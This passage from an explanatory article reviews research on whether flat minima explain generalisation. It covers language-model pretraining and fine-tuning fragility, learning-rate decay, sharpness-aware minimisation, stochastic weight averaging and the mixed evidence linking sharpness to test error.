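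However, the ResNet results are weaker evidence against the hypothesis than they look, because the networks did not reach the same training loss. The plain network fitted its training images perfectly, and the augmented ones not quite perfectly. With cross-entropy, greater confidence by itself lowers both sharpness measures in the table, so part of the plain network's flatness is probably overconfidence. The comparison still shows that such measures are a poor guide for choosing between training methods. Mason-Williams and colleagues also warn that a trend within one architecture or method can reverse in the pooled results, as happened with the CIFAR-10 ResNets of Andriushchenko and colleagues.

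### Language models with equal pretraining loss

An image classifier trains on each image many times, and a gap opens between its performance on those images and on new ones. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a huge collection of text, and it usually goes through most of that text only once. Each batch is practically new data, so there is little generalisation gap for flatness to explain. But pretraining prepares a model for other uses, and flatness may predict how well the model adapts to them.

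In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) studied models that had the same pretraining loss. They generated artificial text from three sources whose word probabilities they could compute: a random grammar, a chain of hidden states, and an existing language model with a reduced vocabulary. They therefore knew the lowest loss any model could reach, and could train models close to it. They then tested the models on classification tasks, such as identifying a hidden state behind a sentence.

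Models with almost the same pretraining loss differed in accuracy on these tasks. Accuracy kept rising when training continued after the loss had levelled off. Larger models did better than smaller ones. Models trained with an extra objective, designed to harm later performance without affecting the pretraining loss, did worse. A table of the true word probabilities has a perfect pretraining loss by definition, but it was less useful for the tasks than the features inside a trained model. In all three comparisons between models, those with a lower Hessian trace did better.

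Liu and colleagues also proved that SGD drifts towards a lower Hessian trace once a model predicts the true probabilities. Gradient noise persists at that point because text is never fully predictable, whereas it disappears when a classifier fits every label. When a model's probabilities are exactly right, the average squared gradient of the cross-entropy loss on single examples equals the trace of the Hessian, so the minimum with the least gradient noise is also the flattest. This result is therefore compatible with the finding of Xu and colleagues that unequal noise can lead SGD to sharper minima.

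This is better evidence than most correlations, because the models had almost equal pretraining loss and, in two of the comparisons, the same architecture. But longer training and a spoiling objective change many things besides the trace. Real text is also too complex for current models to reach the lowest possible loss, so the proof doesn't directly apply to ordinary pretraining.

### Long pretraining and fragile weights

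After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model, for example to follow instructions. Many also quantise it, rounding each weight to a few bits to save memory. Both steps change the weights and can damage what the model learned in pretraining. Sharpness measures this danger almost directly, because it describes how much the loss rises when the weights change. The objection that rescaling changes sharpness without changing the function is also somewhat weaker here. The a·b·x network makes the same predictions at a = 10, b = 0.1 as at a = b = 1, but raising b by 0.1 increases the loss a hundred times as much at the first setting.

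More pretraining can make a model more fragile. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, saved at different points in its pretraining. The copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better before fine-tuning than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token copy was up to 3% worse at following them and about 2% worse on general benchmarks. They did not find this decline in a 7-billion-weight model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

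In smaller models, Springer and colleagues added random noise of a fixed size to the weights and found that it did more harm the longer the model had been pretrained. At first, the model improved faster than this harm grew, so the noisy model also improved. Later, the harm grew faster than the model improved, and further pretraining made the noisy model worse. With larger amounts of noise, this reversal happened earlier in pretraining.

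The step size offers one explanation, because developers normally lower it towards the end of pretraining, which raises the limit on sharpness. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, examined saved copies of five language models. They estimated sharpness from how much a model's predictions changed when they added noise to its weights. Two of the models, SmolLM3 (3 billion weights) and Apertus (8 billion), were trained with a step size that stayed constant for most of the run and fell at the end. Their sharpness stayed level while the step size was constant and rose steeply once it fell. From the same point, fine-tuning also made SmolLM3 forget more.

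*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) finds a similar jump in the damage from rounding. In the OLMo-2 models, the error from 3-bit quantisation grew slowly while the step size fell gradually, then rose sharply when the step size fell steeply. Earlier research concluded that larger training sets cause this kind of damage, but the paper attributes most of that effect to differences in step size.

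Step-size decay may not fully explain why models become fragile, however. In controlled experiments, Springer and colleagues lowered the step size to zero at the end of every run, and longer runs still produced more fragile models. But longer runs also make more updates at small step sizes, which gives sharpness more time to rise, so this result does not rule out decay as a cause. Rofin and colleagues say their own evidence is correlational, so they can't claim causality.

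Experiments that deliberately set the learning rate schedule give stronger evidence about its effects. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) compares models of 1 billion and 8 billion weights, pretrained with and without a final decay in the learning rate. The models without the decay could be worse after pretraining, but they were consistently better after fine-tuning and lay in flatter regions of the loss landscape.

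Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, varied the peak step size and the length of the decay in small models with up to 150 million weights. For a model with 60 million weights, lowering the step size over the last 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but the shortest decay they tried, 5%, gave the best compromise between learning a new task and forgetting old material. Higher peak step sizes also reduced forgetting and the damage from 4-bit rounding, even at ten times the value that gave the lowest pretraining loss. Pretraining with SAM had similar benefits.

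They also checked whether curvature could explain these results. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ and the gradient is close to zero, the pretraining loss rises by about

½ ‖Δ‖² κ

where κ is the curvature in the direction of Δ. For the same distance, halving κ should halve the forgetting. When Watts and colleagues measured κ along the path from each model to its fine-tuned version, it fell steadily as the peak step size in pretraining rose. This is closer to a mechanism than a correlation with overall sharpness, because it uses the direction in which the weights actually moved. The formula usually overestimated the forgetting, though, and the error grew with longer pretraining and larger fine-tuning steps, so it gives a rough upper limit and not a prediction.

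Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each. At the same fine-tuning loss, smaller fine-tuning steps preserved more of the models' original abilities. Large steps in pretraining and small steps in fine-tuning therefore both seem to protect what a model has learned, which is consistent with the CLIP results.

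## Training methods that seek flat minima directly

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Watts and colleagues used to make language models forget less, was originally designed to lower test error. If flat minima generalise better, a training method that seeks them should produce models that generalise better. Training with such a method tests this more directly than looking for a correlation across finished models, because researchers can change only the update rule and keep the data, architecture and step size the same. The test is still imperfect, since a new update rule may change more than flatness.

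### SAM's two gradients

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed minimising the worst loss within a distance ρ of the weights, instead of the loss at the weights themselves:

minimise over w: max L(w + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Finding the exact worst point would take too long, so SAM approximates it by going a distance ρ straight uphill. Take the a·b·x network at a = 2, b = 0.6, where the output is 1.2 instead of 1, and set η = ρ = 0.1. One update then works as follows:

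1. Compute the gradient at the current weights, which is (0.12, 0.40).
2. Rescale it to length ρ and add it to the weights. This leads to a ≈ 2.03, b ≈ 0.70, where the output is 1.41.
3. Compute the gradient at this uphill point, which is (0.29, 0.83).
4. Return to the original weights and subtract η times the second gradient. The new weights are a ≈ 1.97, b ≈ 0.52.

Gradient descent would have moved to a ≈ 1.99, b = 0.56. SAM takes a longer step and balances the weights more, lowering a² − b² by about 0.02, compared with 0.0015 for gradient descent.

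Gradient descent and SAM differ more near the hyperbola of perfect solutions. Gradient descent shrinks the imbalance in proportion to the squared output error, so the shrinking stops as the error vanishes. SAM computes its second gradient at a point off the hyperbola, where the error isn't zero. With these settings it keeps shrinking the imbalance by at least 2ηρ², or 0.2%, per step, and the weights drift towards the flattest minimum at a = b = 1.

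The exact gradient of SAM's objective has an extra term, because the uphill point moves when the weights do. Foret and colleagues dropped this term to save computation. When they put it back in an initial experiment, the results got worse, so SAM's success may not depend on how accurately it minimises the worst-case loss.

### The first results

SAM reduced test error in nearly all the image-classification experiments that Foret and colleagues ran. The table gives some examples. The CIFAR networks used AutoAugment, a strong form of data augmentation.

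| Network and data | Test error without SAM | Test error with SAM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 16.1% | 12.8% |
| PyramidNet with ShakeDrop, CIFAR-100 | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 100 epochs | 22.9% | 22.5% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet, 400 epochs | 20.9% | 18.4% |

The 10.3% error rate was a record in 2020 for CIFAR-100 without extra data. SAM's gain there was small, probably because ShakeDrop already regularises the network heavily. SAM also helped a lot when some training labels were wrong. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels corrupted, a ResNet-32 reached 93.4% test accuracy with SAM and 68.8% with SGD.

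SAM's second gradient roughly doubles the computation per update. To allow for this, Foret and colleagues also trained the CIFAR networks without SAM for twice as many epochs and reported the better result. On ImageNet, going from 200 to 400 epochs made the ordinary ResNet-152 slightly worse and the SAM version slightly better. More computation alone therefore doesn't explain the gains.

SAM also lowered sharpness, as intended. In a wide ResNet without batch normalisation, the largest Hessian eigenvalue was about 24 after ordinary training and 1.0 after training with SAM.

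### Averaging the weights

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) is an older method that needs no second gradient. In *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) typically trained a network in the standard way for about three quarters of the usual time. They then kept the step size fairly high, either holding it constant or cycling it, and averaged the weights saved after each epoch or cycle. Finally, they made one more pass through the data to recompute the batch-normalisation statistics.

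They expected the average to be flatter because SGD with a high step size keeps moving around the edge of a region of good weights instead of settling. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all points in a random cloud lie near its surface, so any single copy of the weights is unlikely to be near the middle, but the average of many copies is likely to be. If 25 copies lie equally far from the centre in independent directions, their average is typically a fifth as far away. From the middle of the region, the weights can move further in any direction before the loss rises, so a sideways shift between training and test loss should do less harm.

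Plots of the loss for a 164-layer ResNet were consistent with this account. The averaged solution lay in the same basin as SGD's, with slightly higher training loss but lower test error. Along random directions, the loss stayed low over a greater distance from the averaged solution than from SGD's, which lay close to a steep rise in loss. For the same number of epochs, averaging raised a wide ResNet's accuracy from 80.8% to 81.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 96.2% to 96.5% on CIFAR-10.

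These gains may have causes other than flatness. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) suggests that averaging removes noise and may act as a substitute for lowering the step size. An experiment by Izmailov and colleagues also supports this explanation. They trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 with a constant step size throughout. The individual copies were about 65% accurate, but their average was 81.7% accurate. A gap that large probably reflects a much better fit, not just a flatter solution with the same loss.

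Averaging weights also approximates an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks. If the networks' weights are close together, the two methods' predictions differ only by a second-order term. Izmailov and colleagues found that the weight-averaged network chose the same label as the ensemble for 95% of test images, while consecutive members of the ensemble agreed on at most 87%. Ensembles often do better than their members regardless of curvature, so flatness may not be the only reason that averaging weights helps.

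### Results on 42 tasks

Kaddour, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*, compared SAM, SWA and a combination that averages SAM's weights. Changes from ordinary training ranged from a loss of about half a point to a gain of 2.6 points, and the pattern depended on the type of task:

- In supervised image classification, SAM improved all eight combinations of network and dataset. SWA added 1.6 to 1.9 points for convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 but nothing for vision transformers.
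- On ten language tasks, all of which involved fine-tuning, SAM had a higher average score than ordinary training on nine, though some differences were within the noise. SWA barely changed the scores.
- On twelve graph tasks, such as predicting missing links in a citation network, SWA helped in ten and SAM in only four.

Even the choice of network could change which method did better. On the citation task, SAM raised the score of one type of graph network by 1.3 points, while SWA slightly lowered it. With another type, SWA raised the score by 1.2 points and SAM lowered it by 0.3. In three of the 42 cases neither method helped. In one of these, a network that predicts the functions of proteins, Kaddour and colleagues found that the lowest points of the training and test loss were in unrelated places. We can't expect flatness to help there, because the shifted-loss argument assumes that the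 two surfaces are similar.

They also measured the largest Hessian eigenvalue on each training batch for two of the tasks. The table gives the median over batches.

| | Ordinary | SWA | SAM | Averaged SAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100: sharpness | 673 | 265 | 237 | 117 |
| Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100: accuracy | 80.9% | 82.6% | 82.8% | 83.2% |
| Graph network on code summaries: sharpness | 16.65 | 16.79 | 11.31 | 9.96 |
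| Graph network on code summaries: F1 score | 15.7 | 16.6 | 16.3 | 16.8 |

For the wide ResNet, the order of sharpness matches the order of accuracy exactly. For the graph network, which summarises Python code, SWA improved the score more than SAM did, without lowering sharpness. SAM's solution was a saddle point with a training loss of 0.18, compared with 0.07 for SWA, so the two solutions don't meet the hypothesis's condition of equal training loss. But a lower top eigenvalue can't explain SWA's gain over ordinary training.

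### Why SAM needs small batches

SAM's objective refers to the whole training set, but in practice each update finds its uphill point on a small group of m examples. Foret and colleagues noticed that smaller groups gave better test results. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2022) compared three kinds of perturbation in ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with batches of 128. Perturbations computed on 128 examples gave a substantial improvement, while random perturbations and those computed on the full training set hardly helped.

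Lower sharpness alone doesn't explain why SAM improves test error. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (2022) proves that full-batch SAM, with a small step size and radius, moves along a valley of minima towards a lower top eigenvalue. If that were what improves test error, full-batch SAM should work well, but it doesn't. The usual theoretical justification for SAM, a PAC-Bayes bound, doesn't explain the improvement either. Its proof concerns random perturbations, and switching to worst-case ones only loosens the bound, which is loosest for small-batch SAM, the one version that works.

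Andriushchenko and Flammarion ruled out two simple explanations for the advantage of small groups. Searching for the worst point with ten steps instead of one brought no noticeable benefit, so small groups don't help by making SAM's search more accurate. The advantage also remained in networks that used a different kind of normalisation, so it doesn't come from improving batch normalisation.

A better explanation involves gradient noise. Consider a simplified SAM that moves uphill by ρ times the gradient, without rescaling it to a fixed length, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion found to work about as well. Its average update follows, to first order in ρ, the gradient of

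L + (ρ/2) · E‖∇L_B‖²

where ∇L_B is the gradient on one group and E is the average over groups. This is the penalty that Smith and colleagues found hidden in SGD's finite steps, with ρ/2 in place of η/4. If two examples have gradients of 1 and −1, the full gradient is zero and full-batch SAM adds no penalty. With one example per group, the average squared gradient is 1, so SAM penalises the disagreement. *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise* (2025) derives terms of this kind and finds that they closely track generalisation. In line with this, *Friendly Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2024) removes the full-gradient part of the perturbation and keeps only the part specific to the batch. This improved on SAM, and by more at larger batch sizes.

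Foret and colleagues found that sharpness predicts the generalisation gap better when it is measured on small groups of examples. This could mean that flatness does matter when measured this way, but the measure still fails in some comparisons. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured sharpness on groups of 128 in networks that had fitted their training data. SAM with batches of 1,024 found flatter solutions than ordinary training with batches of 128, but its test error was higher, at 6.80% against 6.17% on CIFAR-10 and 28.31% against 25.06% on CIFAR-100. When SAM and ordinary training used the same batch size, the method that found flatter solutions also had the lower test error.

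### Explanations based on what the network learns

When a network fits every example exactly, each example's gradient is zero, so the simplified SAM stays at that solution, whether it is sharp or flat. Any benefit must therefore come from the path that training takes to the solution. Andriushchenko and Flammarion analysed this path for a linear model whose coefficients are differences of squared weights. They showed that SAM reaches the solution that gradient flow would reach from smaller starting weights, and that small starting weights favour solutions with few nonzero coefficients, which helps if only a few inputs matter. The effect is about n times as strong with one example per group as with all n examples together, which matches the preference for small groups.

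The same study found that the timing of SAM matters in deep networks. Using SAM for the first 70% of training on CIFAR-100 and then switching to the ordinary method gave no benefit. Switching to SAM only near the end clearly lowered the test error, and the new solution lay in the same basin as the old one. SAM can therefore help by moving to a better point in the current basin, without having to steer training into a different one early on.

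Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, explain such a preference by how examples share features. When the output gradients of the 300 examples are perpendicular, as in the case described earlier, SGD is much less stable than gradient descent. If all 300 examples rely on one shared feature, their gradients are parallel, and a single example has no more curvature than the full loss. SGD can therefore be stable at a solution that uses shared features but unstable at an equally sharp one that memorises. Chang and Khanna prove results of this kind for SGD and find that SAM strengthens the bias towards simple solutions.

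Other researchers propose nearly the opposite. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (2024) attributes better features to more balanced learning among them. Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, found a mechanism that can favour weak features in a two-layer version of a linear classifier. For a single example with features of size μ₁, μ₂ and so on, and equal weights in both layers, each feature's weights grow at a rate proportional to

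μ − (ρ/N) μ²

where N increases with the size of the weights. With features of size 1 and 2 and ρ/N = 0.4, the rates are 0.6 and 0.4, so the weaker feature grows faster. Once the weights have grown enough for ρ/N to fall to 0.1, the rates are 0.9 and 1.6, and the stronger feature takes over. If training continues for ever and the loss reaches zero, SAM's classifier ends up pointing in the same direction as gradient descent's. The effect matters only because real training stops.

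A bias towards few features and a tendency to spread learning over more of them can't both be the general reason for SAM's success, but they may hold in different networks or at different times in training. Either would change what the network computes, so it could lower test error even if sharpness didn't affect that error.

### How sharp a minimum SAM can hold

SAM has its own stability limit, which depends on the radius ρ and the length of the gradient. Suppose the gradient points along a direction with curvature λ. The uphill move adds ρλ to the gradient's length, so a SAM step is 1 + ρλ/‖∇L‖ times as long as a gradient descent step. For stability, ηλ times this factor must be at most 2. With η = 0.01, gradient descent is stable up to a sharpness of 200. With the same η and ρ = 0.05, SAM is stable only up to 54 when the gradient has length 1, and up to 19 when it has length 0.1.

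*Sharpness-Aware Minimization and the Edge of Stability* (2023) derives a limit of this kind and finds that SAM operates at it in experiments. The limit was often far below 2/η, even early in training. SAM thus strengthens the first link, from the optimiser's settings to flatness.

Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, extended the analysis to small batches. For a minimum that fits the data exactly, they derive

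λ ≤ ∛( BΓ / (2ρη²) )

where λ is the largest eigenvalue, B is the batch size and Γ is an upper limit on the average length of the gradient. Doubling the radius lowers this limit by 21%, while doubling the step size lowers it by 37%, if Γ stays the same. The derivation uses squared error and assumes that the full gradient is negligible compared with those of single examples, so the exact numbers are a rough guide.

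To test the prediction, Deng and Pang trained 900 networks on CIFAR-100, using two architectures, five batch sizes, five step sizes and 18 runs for each combination. Networks trained with a larger radius were consistently less sharp, but their test accuracy could fall when the radius became too large. Deng and Pang attribute the drop to perturbations too large for SAM's approximation of the worst point to hold. Flatness may still help at moderate radii, but the result shows that lower sharpness doesn't guarantee better accuracy, even within one method.

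In *Rényi Sharpness*, Zhang, Sun and Liu (2026) propose that the unevenness of the Hessian's eigenvalues matters more than their size. They measure this unevenness one layer at a time, after dividing each eigenvalue by the trace. In their experiments, a variant of SAM that penalises unevenness did far better than ordinary SAM. But multiplying all the eigenvalues by 100 leaves their measure unchanged, so its success would support a different hypothesis from the low-curvature one.

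### Language models

SAM has worked less well in language-model pretraining than in image classification. In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with up to 1.2 billion weights on web text. At most sizes, SAM ended with a slightly higher loss on held-out text than AdamW, despite using twice the computation. The best radius was the smallest they tried, and results quickly got worse with larger ones. At 1.2 billion weights, SAM runs broke down numerically unless the radius started small and grew.

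SAM did make the solutions flatter. These are the results for models with 24 million weights:

| Method | Held-out loss | Largest eigenvalue | Hessian trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.6 | 4,898 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.7 | 3,325 |
| Functional-SAM, rescaled | 3.63 | 6.2 | 2,687 |

Singh and colleagues explain the failure by separating two ways to reduce sharpness. Training can make the network's function less sensitive to its weights, or it can make the network's predictions more confident, which lowers the curvature of cross-entropy even if the predictions are wrong. In image classifiers, the two effects contributed about equally to the direction in which SAM reduces sharpness, but in language models the confidence effect dominated.

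Functional-SAM blocks that route by computing the errors in the predictions at the original weights and using the uphill point only to work out how the outputs depend on the weights. The version in the table also rescales the uphill move with Adam's per-weight step sizes. It had a lower held-out loss than AdamW at every model size, including 2.61 against 2.63 at 1.2 billion weights. Both methods made the same number of updates, so AdamW used half as much computation.

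There was almost no generalisation gap, as is usual in pretraining, so Functional-SAM's lower loss is evidence that it trains the model better, not that it prevents overfitting.

The table also shows why success with a flatness-seeking method is hard to interpret. Functional-SAM lowered both the largest eigenvalue and the loss, which on its own would look like support for flat minima, but SAM lowered the eigenvalue much further and increased the loss. Functional-SAM also had the lowest trace, but SAM had a lower trace than AdamW despite its higher loss. Sharpness did not consistently track accuracy in the SAM experiments by Kaur and colleagues and by Mason-Williams and colleagues either. SAM changes the penalty on gradient noise, the order in which a network learns features and the confidence of its predictions. Any of these changes could lower sharpness and test error separately, so lowering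 both doesn't show that one caused the other.
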